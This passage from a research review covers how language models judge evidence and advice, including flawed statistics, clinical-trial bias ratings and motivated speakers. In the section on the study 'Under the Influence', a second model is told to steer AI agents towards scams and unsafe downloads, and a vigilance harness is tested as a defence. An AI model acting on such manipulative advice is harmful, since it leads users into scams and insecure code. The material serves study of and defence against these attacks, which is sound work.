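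When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over the bare claim. Jargon that didn't suit the task had little effect, so not all technical language influenced the models. But impossible statistics worked almost as well as valid ones, adding about 74% as much influence to a description of the method.

### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

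The models could often find the flaws when that was their only task. Pradhan and Goley showed each model the analyst's message alone, told it that it was a statistical reviewer, and asked it to identify any statistical issues. The table gives the share of reviews that named the specific flaw.

| Model | Retention interval | Advertising p-value | Disease correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
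| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |

These figures flatter the models a little, because they also criticised every valid message.

In the chat, the models rarely raised the problem. The five models whose written reasoning was available questioned the retention interval there in 12% to 29% of cases, and the disease correlation, which they had mostly caught as reviewers, in 1% to 6%. Models that had doubts often endorsed the analyst anyway. When the Claude models questioned the interval, Haiku still endorsed the analyst in 77% of cases, Opus in 65% and Sonnet in 48%.

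In one of these cases, the analyst had claimed 49% and the others averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the interval "suspicious", but still gave the analyst "significant weight" and settled on 52% to 55%. In another case, Qwen noted that an interval was almost too precise, then continued, "assuming it's correct". The percentages for doubt and endorsement are approximate because another model classified the reasoning, and its labels for doubt agreed only moderately with a human's (a kappa of 0.46).

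### Whether a sound method deserves weight anyway

The models can be defended here, because most of the errors that Brown and Heathers traced were slips in reporting. An analyst with 18 months of data and one absurd interval may have mistyped the interval, and a sensible reader might then ignore it and still prefer the analyst to a partner with a hunch. Pradhan and Goley accept that giving weight to a valid method is reasonable.

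If that is what the models were doing, adding the impossible statistics should have had no effect beyond that of the method alone. This can be checked against Pradhan and Goley's results for the separate scenarios. They calculated how far the estimate moved when each source switched between a high and a low figure, and what share of the total movement was due to the analyst. If all four sources counted equally, the analyst's share would be 25%.

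| Model | Retention: method only | With valid interval | With impossible interval | Disease: method only | With valid correlation | With impossible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
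| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

The defence fits Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 almost perfectly for the retention interval. They gave the analyst extra credit for a valid interval and essentially none for an impossible one. So the 74% average hides a real difference, and they used what they knew about the interval, even though Opus and Sonnet seldom mentioned it in their reasoning.

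The defence fails for the disease correlation, where the impossible figure increased the analyst's influence in all six models, and by more than the valid figure did. The models seem to have treated 0.97 as a better score than 0.71. Five of them usually recognised the problem when they reviewed the message on its own, so this is the clearest case of models not using what they can recognise.

The advertising scenario is less informative. Impossible p-values raised the analyst's influence at least as much as valid ones did, but the models hardly ever recognised that flaw. It is also debatable whether it was a flaw. The limit of 1 in 3,432 applies to one kind of test, and the analyst doesn't say which test was used. Another method could give a smaller p-value, though the analyst might be wrong to rely on it.

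Ignoring an impossible number may also be too generous to the analyst who reported it. Suppose 80% of analysts are careful, and impossible intervals appear in 1% of careful analysts' reports and 10% of careless analysts' reports. Seeing an impossible interval then lowers the probability that the analyst is careful from 80% to 29%, so a reader should trust the analyst less than if the message had contained no statistics. Opus's choices followed this pattern when Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible instead of asking for an estimate. In the retention scenario, it chose the analyst 94% of the time when the message described only the method, 98% with a valid interval, and 52% with an impossible one. Haiku's choices moved in the wrong direction, from 51% with the method alone to 76% with the impossible interval.

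### Warnings and checklists

Pradhan and Goley then added instructions to the prompt. A general request to evaluate the sources critically had little effect. In a second prompt, they told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third prompt was a checklist that nearly gave away the answer, with instructions to compare the precision of each figure with the sample size, look for correlations above known limits, check whether the method suited the study, and give less weight to sources that failed these checks.

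The table shows the Source Preference Index before and after adding the checklist, in chats where the analyst stood alone.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
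| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced blanket scepticism rather than discernment. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 trusted impossible statistics much less, but also trusted valid ones less. Haiku's trust in impossible statistics hardly changed, and Qwen's and OLMo's increased.

That verdict seems somewhat too harsh. The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, for example from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4, which lost very little trust in the valid figures. The checklist therefore helped the models tell the two apart, though it also changed how much they trusted sources that had nothing wrong with them. It is hard to say how much that matters, because nobody knows how far one analyst with valid statistics should outweigh three other sources. A more practical objection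 is that the writer of such a checklist has to know which kinds of flaw to expect. With the second prompt, which gave no such hints, the gap was 0.20 in Opus but at most 0.14 in the other models.

### What happens inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also examined the activations of Qwen and OLMo, whose parameters are public. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a network produces as it processes text. A probe is a simple test of whether they contain a particular piece of information. The researchers averaged the activations for chats in which the analyst used a sound method, did the same for chats with unsuitable jargon, and used the difference between the averages to sort new chats. They built each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so it could succeed only by detecting something the scenarios share.

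The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random chat of one kind above a random chat of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo at distinguishing sound methods from unsuitable ones, but only 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo at distinguishing valid numbers from impossible ones. Both models seem to have a general representation of whether an analysis is appropriate, but not of whether the numbers make sense.

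When the models read the analyst's message alone, the probes for valid numbers scored 0.87 and 0.88 on average. Pradhan and Goley infer that the surrounding chat suppresses a signal that the models otherwise have. The scores support this less than they appear to, because the average counts a probe that sorts every message backwards as perfect, and the disease probe sorted the retention messages this way. The advertising probe also worked perfectly on the retention messages, although Qwen and OLMo had almost never spotted the advertising flaw. The impossible messages in both scenarios contain a p-value with a long string of zeros, so the probe may have been detecting the zeros.

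Another method, causal tracing, tests whether a model uses the information. The researchers scrambled the model's input for the analyst's description of the method and statistics, which changed the model's estimate. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the original estimate. In Qwen, the description of the method mattered most in the lower layers, and the position where the model writes its answer became more important at around layer 50 of 64. The pattern was almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. The researchers also analysed the network's components separately and found none that pushed the estimate away from the analyst when the statistics were impossible.

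The description had much less effect on the estimate when other sources agreed with the analyst. So a fabricated report would have the most influence when no other source supports it, which is when a reader most needs to check it. In these experiments, however, the models had to answer without reasoning first. The main pattern was similar with reasoning on and off in the four models that allow both, but the tracing doesn't show what happens during a long chain of reasoning.

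OLMo's published training stages show when these habits develop. After training on example answers, the index was 0.44 higher for a sound method than for an unsuitable one. This gap was 0.39 after training on human preferences, then 0.53 and 0.61 after two rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The gap between valid and impossible statistics was 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 at the same stages. Reinforcement learning widened both gaps, but it widened the one for methods far more.

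Pradhan and Goley suggest that models miss some impossible numbers because of how they are trained. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, so pretraining gives a model little reason to check them, and reinforcement learning rewards reasoning from the quantities in a problem rather than doubting them. Pradhan and Goley didn't test this explanation, which would also predict that models miss impossible numbers of every kind, yet Opus and Sonnet handled the retention interval rather well.

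### Risk of bias in clinical trials

A study can have consistent numbers and still mislead because of how researchers ran it. Medical reviewers call this risk of bias, and Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a standard tool for assessing it in randomised trials, called RoB 2. The tool covers five areas:

- **Randomisation.** If doctors can guess which treatment the next patient will get, they can steer healthier patients towards the new drug.
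- **Departures from the planned treatment.** Patients and staff who know who is getting what may behave differently, which is why many trials are blinded.
- **Missing results.** Patients who drop out may be the ones who did badly.
- **Measurement.** A patient who knows that she received the real drug may report less pain. Deaths are harder to influence.
- **Selective reporting.** Researchers who measured pain in six ways may publish the most favourable one.

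The last of these is the problem of the advocate who shows three favourable results out of ten.

For each area, the assessor answers three to seven "signalling questions", such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Flowcharts turn the answers into a rating for each area of low risk, some concerns or high risk, then combine the five ratings into an overall one (*ROBoto2*, 2025). The overall rating is generally that of the worst area.

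Models have so far agreed poorly with published risk-of-bias ratings. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek v3, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok 3 in spring 2025. Kappa for the overall rating ranged from 0.06 to 0.13, little better than chance, on 100 trials rated with RoB 2, and from 0.27 to 0.39 on another 100 rated with Cochrane's older and simpler tool. Most of the models also showed a milder form of blanket scepticism, finding at least some concerns in the majority of the RoB 2 trials.

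But human experts often disagree with each other too. Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual kappa between trained reviewers on RoB 2 at 0.15 to 0.20. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites estimates of human agreement from 16% to 81%, and *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports significant differences between Cochrane's published ratings and those of experienced reviewers. If a model scores low against human ratings, the model, the ratings or both could be wrong.

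*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by adding a second set of human ratings. For 50 trials, it compared o3's ratings and the original reviewers' ratings with those of its own panel, which had not seen the other ratings. The table gives weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement.

| Area | o3 and the panel | Original reviewers and the panel |
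|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Departures from the planned treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing results | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Measurement | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Selective reporting | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The model did about as well as the original reviewers on missing results, measurement and selective reporting, and worse in the other two areas. With only 50 trials, most of these differences could be due to chance. The model rated 34% of the trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers. The panel was also stricter than the original reviewers, so a strict rating isn't necessarily a mistake.

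Judging selective reporting requires the plan that the researchers registered before the trial, which is separate from the article. Nyrhi and colleagues found that the models failed to retrieve public protocols even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. But this didn't explain the poor overall agreement, which hardly changed when they filled in the human rating for selective reporting. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, describe a newer system that gives models the registration and protocol along with the paper, and links each judgement to a passage that a human can look up. They have run it on 4,347 papers, which shows that assessment on this scale is feasible.

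### Right answers on the wrong grounds

A model can give a trial the right rating for a bad reason. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, a benchmark published in September 2026, Huang, Tang and colleagues tried to distinguish correct ratings from sound reasoning, using 860 trials and ten models.

In the first part, each model answered 22 signalling questions about a trial and also gave its own ratings. Software then applied the official flowcharts to the model's answers and compared the results with those ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, matched the flowcharts on 87.6% of the ratings for separate areas and followed the rule for the overall rating 99.6% of the time. But it was consistent throughout the whole process on only 45.1% of the items. The figure was 29.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23.8% for GPT-5.1, and 0% for Llama 3.3 70B.

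Huang and colleagues describe this as errors compounding over many steps. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, most of the loss comes from one area, departures from the planned treatment, where its rating matched the flowchart only 58.5% of the time. Its results for the other four areas alone would imply full agreement in about 81% of cases. The mismatches are easy to prevent by having the model answer only the signalling questions while software works out the rating, as *AutoForest* (2026) allows. Huang and colleagues report that enforcing the rules this way made all the models more accurate, by 2% to 24%. A consistent rating can still be wrong if the model has misread the trial.

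The second part tested whether models relied on the right evidence. Experts using the older Cochrane tool had copied out the sentences that justified their ratings, and each model had to give both a rating and a supporting quotation. Huang and colleagues counted a quotation as correct if the words it shared with the expert's made up at least 80% of all the words in either. Depending on the model, 32% to 48% of all answers were what they call blind guesses, with a correct rating but an incorrect quotation.

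The term "blind guess" is too harsh for many of these answers. If an expert copied 20 words and the model quoted the same 20 plus the next 10, the overlap is only 0.67, and a good answer counts as a blind guess. The rate also depends heavily on the overlap threshold, rising for Gemini 3 Flash from 3.1% at a threshold of 0.1 to 46.5% at 0.9. So the benchmark shows that models often quote different text from the experts, but not how often they were guessing.

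There is better evidence for the opposite failure: models that found the expert's sentence still gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases. These rates stayed fairly stable as the threshold changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and Baichuan M2, a medical model, the highest. Some of these errors may occur because the sentences alone don't contain enough information. In a small test, one model gave 61.4% correct ratings when it saw only the experts' sentences, about three percentage points fewer than with the usual longer context. For example, a rating based on "patients were randomly assigned" also depends on whether and how the paper describes the method of assignment.

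Reviewers rate trials to decide how much each should count towards a conclusion, and models have trouble with that step too. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), leading models given the same studies as the human reviewers missed the reviews' conclusions in at least 37% of cases. A model could miss a conclusion by trusting a badly run trial or by misreading a result, so poor judgement of the trials may account for only some of these misses.

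## What the source gains from being believed

A trial can pass every check for risk of bias and still come from the company that sells the drug. A reader who knows this has to decide whether to believe the result less, and by how much.

A source has an incentive to mislead if it would gain from readers believing a claim even if the claim were false. This incentive doesn't make the source a liar. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Selective truths* (2026) that a source can act on such an incentive just by selecting what it reports.

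Incompetence, the other defect that Sperber and colleagues warn about, affects a source's advice differently. Suppose one shop assistant knows nothing about phones and recommends one at random, so the advice is worthless whichever phone it favors. Another assistant knows phones well but earns a commission on the expensive model. If the second assistant recommends the expensive model, the customer learns little, but if the assistant recommends the cheap one, the customer should listen, because the commission can't explain that advice.

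### A speaker who weighs two rewards

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, turned this kind of reasoning into equations. They start with what the speaker wants. If the listener takes some action a, such as signing up for a credit card, the listener gains R_L(a) and the speaker gains R_S(a). The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

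R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about its own reward.

The speaker then chooses words by thinking about what they would lead a trusting listener to do. The probability of saying u is proportional to

exp(β × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u))

where π(a | u) is the probability that a listener who takes u at face value will choose action a, and the sum runs over all the actions. The higher β is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most rewarding words.

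A vigilant listener knows all this and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) × P(R_L) × P(R_S) × P(λ)

A listener who isn't sure how benevolent the speaker is, or how much the speaker earns, averages over the possibilities.

Suppose one of two credit cards, A and B, is worth 1 to you and the other is worth 0, and you have no idea which. The speaker knows, and gets a bonus worth 1 if you take card A. Let β be 5, and assume a trusting listener always follows the advice. A friend has a λ of 0.8 and a salesman 0.2.

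If A is the better card, both speakers gain by recommending it and do so 99.3% of the time. If B is better, the friend values your taking A at 0.2 and your taking B at 0.8, so the friend rarely recommends A. The salesman's values are reversed, so he nearly always recommends A.

| Speaker | Recommends A if A is better | Recommends A if B is better | Likelihood ratio | Your belief that A is better |
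|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend with a bonus | 99.3% | 4.7% | 20.9 | 95% |
| Salesman on commission | 99.3% | 95.3% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Friend without a bonus | 98.2% | 1.8% | 54.6 | 98% |
| Salesman without a commission | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.7 | 73% |

The payment lowers your belief by 22 percentage points when the salesman makes the recommendation, but by only 3 when the friend does. The payment is another possible explanation for the advice, but a less plausible one when the advice comes from someone who cares about you. If the salesman recommends card B and gives up his commission, you should be 88% sure that B is better.

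In this example the speaker can only name a card. Economists have also studied how much detail a speaker with a stake in the outcome can credibly convey through cheap talk, their term for claims the listener can't check. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic result that cheap talk becomes less informative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, until it conveys nothing.

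*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives exact figures for this result, which can be restated in terms of a used-car sale. A dealer knows a car's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and wants the buyer to think it is 12 points better than it is. He can't credibly report an exact score, because the buyer would expect it to be inflated. He can credibly say only whether the car is below or above 26. A buyer who hears "below" will assume the average for that range, 13, and one who hears "above" will assume 63. A dealer whose car is exactly 26 wants the buyer to believe 38, which is 25 points from either average, so he gains nothing by choosing one category over the other. If the dealer wants the buyer to overestimate the car by only 4 points, he can credibly use four categories, and if by only 1 point, seven. A buyer may therefore have good reason to believe a dealer's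 rough description but not a precise one.

### How people judge paid recommendations

Oktar and colleagues first tested their model on 77 people, who imagined that someone recommended a credit card and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. As the model predicts, people trusted the recommendation less when the bonus was larger and more when it came from someone close to them. Their ratings of the card fell below neutral when a stranger would earn a bonus. The salesman in the example can't have that effect, because his likelihood ratio can't drop below one. Perhaps people suspected that a good card wouldn't need such a large bonus.

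A larger study by the same researchers, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), tested 626 people and added recommendations from doctors and estate agents. The rational model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. For individuals, the average correlation was 0.60. But a simple rule that subtracts the speaker's payment from the speaker's benevolence explained the ratings just as well (31.9% of the variation, against 31.7% for the rational model). So someone who matches the rational model on these questions may not be reasoning backwards from the speaker's goals.

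### Advice and spied answers

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. The first tested whether language models treat deliberate advice differently from information nobody meant to pass on.

Two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more were blue. Player 2 had harder pictures with the same answers. After guessing, Player 2 saw a number from Player 1 and could revise the guess. The number was either advice, which could be dishonest, or Player 1's real answer, which Player 2 had "spied". In some games both players earned money if either was right, while in others only the player with more correct answers did.

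GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, and further in cooperative games than in competitive ones. In an earlier experiment, human players moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards spied answers. The models' prompt stated in emphasised text that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed the real guess. The experiment therefore shows that models can use this distinction when the prompt points it out, but not that they would notice it themselves.

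When Wu and colleagues asked the models to reason before revising, the models moved their guesses further in all four conditions, and by more than 60% in three of them. Wu and colleagues think the reasoning may have made the models too trusting, but that isn't clear, because the models' first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time, compared with 55% for people. A player who guesses that poorly should probably give a lot of weight to someone with an easier picture.

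### Recommendations with known payments

The second experiment used the three scenarios from the study of 626 people. Each scenario combined four characters with four possible payments, making 16 recommendations. In the medical scenario, for example, a doctor prescribed a new drug after receiving $0, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 from its manufacturer. The doctor was someone found online, someone who had been recommended, a friend or the patient's mother.

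Each language model rated the recommended option from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). In separate conversations, it rated how much each character cared about the listener, which gives λ, and how much each payment would matter to the character, which gives R_S. Wu and colleagues fitted the rational model to these ratings and correlated its predictions for the 16 recommendations with the language model's actual ratings. The table gives averages over all scenarios and prompts.

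| Language model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

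The middle column measures consistency with the language model's own ratings of trust and payment. It does not measure whether the model was right about the card, the drug or the house, because the scenarios give no true answer. A model that considered strangers devoted and mothers selfish could still score 1, as long as it believed the strangers. Subtracting 20 points from every rating would not change this correlation or the correlation with people's ratings, so neither shows whether a model trusts everyone too much or too little. Since the simple rule predicts human answers as well as the rational model does, a high correlation with people's ratings could come from either.

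DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.33 is the average of 0.79, when the prompt addressed the model as the person receiving the advice ("you are interested in getting a credit card"), and −0.14, when a user described the same situation and asked for the model's opinion. The second format is closer to how people use chatbots. Two other reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also did worse with it, but only by about 0.1.

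Wu and colleagues describe the −0.14 as complete insensitivity to trustworthiness and incentives, but their other figures suggest something less extreme. In that role, DeepSeek-R1's ratings still correlated with people's at 0.45. When the researchers fitted the rational model to its ratings of trust and payment, the predictions matched people's judgments at only 0.16, down from 0.82 in the first role. So the problem probably lay partly in how DeepSeek-R1 rated the characters and payments, not only in how it used those ratings. DeepSeek-R1 also answered each question only 10 times, compared with 40 or 80 for the non-reasoning models.

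### Sponsored videos

The third experiment replaced the short stories with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. GPT-4o first removed the brand names so that prior knowledge of a product couldn't influence the ratings. Then GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the product's quality, the value of the deal to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. Wu and colleagues compared the quality ratings with the rational model as before.

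Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19, and most were close to zero. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, with attention to its "intentions and incentives". All 12 correlations rose, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. The highest correlation was now 0.31, for GPT-4o, so the rational model accounted for about 10% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings.

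The correlation drops from about 0.9 to nearly zero, but between two very different tasks. In the second experiment, only the speaker and the payment changed, so nothing else could affect the ratings. The videos advertise products ranging from VPNs to nutrition drinks, and every YouTuber in them is being paid. A sensible viewer might discount all the advertisements by a similar amount and then rate the products mainly on what they are, and so get a low correlation without being naive. Wu and colleagues raise a related possibility, that the models may have used clues about the speakers' competence, which the rational model ignores.

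They also suggest that long transcripts distract the models, because the correlations were generally higher for the shortest quarter of the messages than for the longest. In one condition, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter and about zero for the longest. But the effect of length is uncertain, because 6 of the 24 correlations in this comparison are zero to at least 14 decimal places, as one would expect if the fitted rational model had predicted the same quality for every video.

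All these language models date from early 2025 or before. The prompt about motives made the models more consistent with their own views of the YouTubers, but nobody checked whether it made them better at judging the products.

### Agents that follow bad advice

A newer study measured success on tasks with right answers. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six recent models three kinds of task, working as agents that choose actions and not just answers:

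- **Websites.** Follow links to a safe download of a video game and avoid sites with viruses (4 tasks).
- **Listings.** Choose the best of four real second-hand offers, one of which is a scam (10 tasks).
- **Code.** Choose which of four proposed changes fixes a security flaw in a program (10 tasks).

A second model, GPT-5, sent the agent a suggestion at every step. Robinson and colleagues gave this adviser the correct solution and told it either to help the agent or to steer the agent away from the best choice. The agent didn't know which instruction the adviser had received. A malicious adviser might praise a suspiciously cheap classic car as a bargain.

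On average, the agents succeeded on 71.2% of tasks without advice, 91.1% with helpful advice and 30.6% with malicious advice. On the listings, malicious advice lowered their success rate to 21.7%, slightly worse than picking an offer at random.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the same models to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step).

| Agent | Success alone | With malicious advice | With helpful advice | Rating of malicious advice | Rating of helpful advice |
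|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% | −0.65 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% | −0.51 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% | −0.17 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% | −0.49 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% | −0.39 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% | −0.63 | 0.50 |

Every model rated the harmful advice below zero on average and the helpful advice well above zero. As with impossible statistics, the models could recognize a problem but failed to use that ability. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents can evaluate advice but trust the adviser too much to do so. They suggest that training on human preferences may cause this, but they didn't test that.

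The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Averages don't show how often an agent followed advice it had rated as harmful. On the websites, the models rated even helpful advice at only 0.05, so they had trouble recognising a good step. The number of tasks is also small. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all four website tasks under malicious advice but lost only 10 points on the code.

The agents also knew less than the listener with the credit cards. They weren't told what the adviser stood to gain, so they could judge its motives only from the quality of its advice. On average, they gained 19.9 points from helpful advice and lost 40.6 from malicious advice, so trusting an unknown adviser in this way benefits them if more than about two thirds of advisers are helpful. Colleagues probably meet that threshold, but strangers on the internet may not.

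### A harness that checks the adviser

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the advice was correct. The second was a "vigilance harness", a program that asks the model three questions in separate conversations and combines the answers. The model first works out which action the adviser wants. It then rates that action with a value v between −1 and 1, without seeing the adviser's arguments. It also chooses its own action without seeing the advice.

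The harness keeps a running estimate, which Robinson and colleagues also call λ, of how far to rely on the adviser. It starts at 0.5. After each rating, the harness computes

ℓ = (1 + v) ÷ 2

p = ℓλ ÷ (ℓλ + (1 − ℓ)(1 − λ))

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (p − λ)

The first line turns the rating into the likelihood that the adviser is benevolent, and the second applies Bayes' rule. The third moves λ part of the way towards the result, with larger steps for stronger ratings. If the agent's choice differs from the adviser's, the harness follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, the agent's estimated success rate without help.

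Suppose τ is 0.7. The average rating for malicious advice, −0.47, lowers λ to 0.44, and the average rating for helpful advice, 0.54, raises it only to 0.57, so the agent ignores the adviser in both cases. On a single decision, the rating has to be about 0.9 for the agent to change its choice.

| Method | Success with malicious advice | With helpful advice | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
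| Adviser, no protection | 30.6% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| Adviser and warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Adviser and harness | 66.9% | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The harness recovered 36.4 of the 40.6 points lost to malicious advice, twice as much as the warning did, but it also lost 17.2 points when the advice was helpful. Overall, the agents did about as well as they would have with no adviser, so at this setting the harness comes close to blanket scepticism.

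The code tasks were an exception. The models rated helpful advice on them at 0.92, high enough for the harness to act on it, and their success rate rose from 67% without advice to 83% with it.

A lower τ makes more use of the ratings. Robinson and colleagues also tried fixing τ at 0.5, which on a single decision means following any advice with a rating above zero. On the listings, the agents succeeded 58% of the time with malicious advice and 93% with helpful advice, an average of 76%, compared with 68% for agents working alone. On the code, the average was 78%, compared with 67%. But on the websites, where the ratings were poor and mistakes could add up over several steps, success fell to 46% and 33%. The harness can only be as selective as the ratings allow, and in a separate test on a box-pushing puzzle, where the models were worse at recognising harmful moves, the simple warning beat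 it.

### When suspicion is misplaced

An incentive can also make a source more reliable. If the salesman earned his commission only when you ended up with the better card, the same selfish salesman would recommend that card 99% of the time. His recommendation would then be stronger evidence than it was without any commission.

People understand this, at least after an explanation. In a second experiment in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, 555 people read versions of the same stories in which the speaker gained when the listener did. The credit card company, for instance, split the referral bonus equally between them. Larger payments now made people trust the recommendation more. The rational model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.96 in all three scenarios, while those of the simple rule of subtracting payment from benevolence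 correlated negatively, from −0.21 to −0.59. The researchers excluded 83 people who hadn't understood that the rewards were shared, so the result applies only to those who had.

Wu and colleagues used only the version in which payments give a reason for doubt. A language model that had simply learned to distrust paid speakers would do well on their test and badly on this one.

A good teacher chooses examples for their effect on the student, as an advocate chooses evidence for its effect on a judge, but the student should learn more from a helpful choice than from a random one. Suppose a student thinks a hidden rule is equally likely to cover all the even numbers up to 100 or only the multiples of ten, and then sees the number 20, drawn at random from those that fit the rule. There are 50 even numbers and 10 multiples of ten, so 20 is five times as likely under the narrower rule, and the student's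 belief in that rule should rise from 50% to 83%. If a teacher picked the 20, the evidence is stronger, because a teacher who wanted to make clear that the rule covered all even numbers would have picked something like 14. If teachers take this care 90% of the time and otherwise pick at random, 20 is 50 times as likely under the narrower rule, and the student should be 98% sure of it.

In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the motivated-speaker model to this kind of situation, replacing the salesman with a language teacher who weighs the student's progress against personal interests, such as selling a course. The student has to work out whether a remark was meant as teaching, whether the teacher cares more about long-term understanding or immediate results, and what the teacher gains. They argue that students should neither trust naively nor doubt everything. They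 also report that a prompt built on this model brought language models closer to the rational predictions than ordinary prompts did.

That last result isn't reliable. The 30 correlations that Chen and colleagues report for ten comparison models on tutoring tasks are identical to the ones Wu and colleagues obtained with credit cards, drugs and houses. Another 16 figures, supposedly from language lessons, match the YouTube results. Whatever the explanation, we can't tell from these figures how the comparison models did on teaching, or whether the new prompt improved anything.

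The scoring of one of Chen and colleagues' tasks also has a problem. They compare how far a student revises a translation after a teacher's deliberate correction and after accidentally seeing the teacher's own attempt, and they count a smaller revision after the correction as better vigilance. This seems backwards for a teacher who wants the student to learn, for the same reason that a chosen 20 is more informative than a random one, though it makes sense for a rival in a guessing game.

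Counting how often a reader rejects something true is a better way to detect misplaced suspicion. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) does this in a game called MixTalk, in which one language model tries to persuade another in settings such as hiring, insurance claims and used-car sales. The receiver has a limited budget for checking the sender's claims, and some claims can't be checked. The paper measures "skepticism" by how many claims the receiver rejects, weighted by importance, and "paranoia" by how many of those were true. A receiver that rejected every claim would get the highest possible score on both. In a tournament of five leading models in early 2026, those that were good at persuading were often worse at judging others' claims.

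## Reliability and independence of sources

A source's reliability is the share of its past reports that proved correct, which a reader may know even without knowing what the source stands to gain. Two sources are independent if their reports have separate evidence lineages, so that each goes back to its own observation. A forecaster who is right nine days in ten is reliable. A second forecaster who just reads out the first one's forecast is equally reliable but not independent, so listening to both is no better than listening to one.

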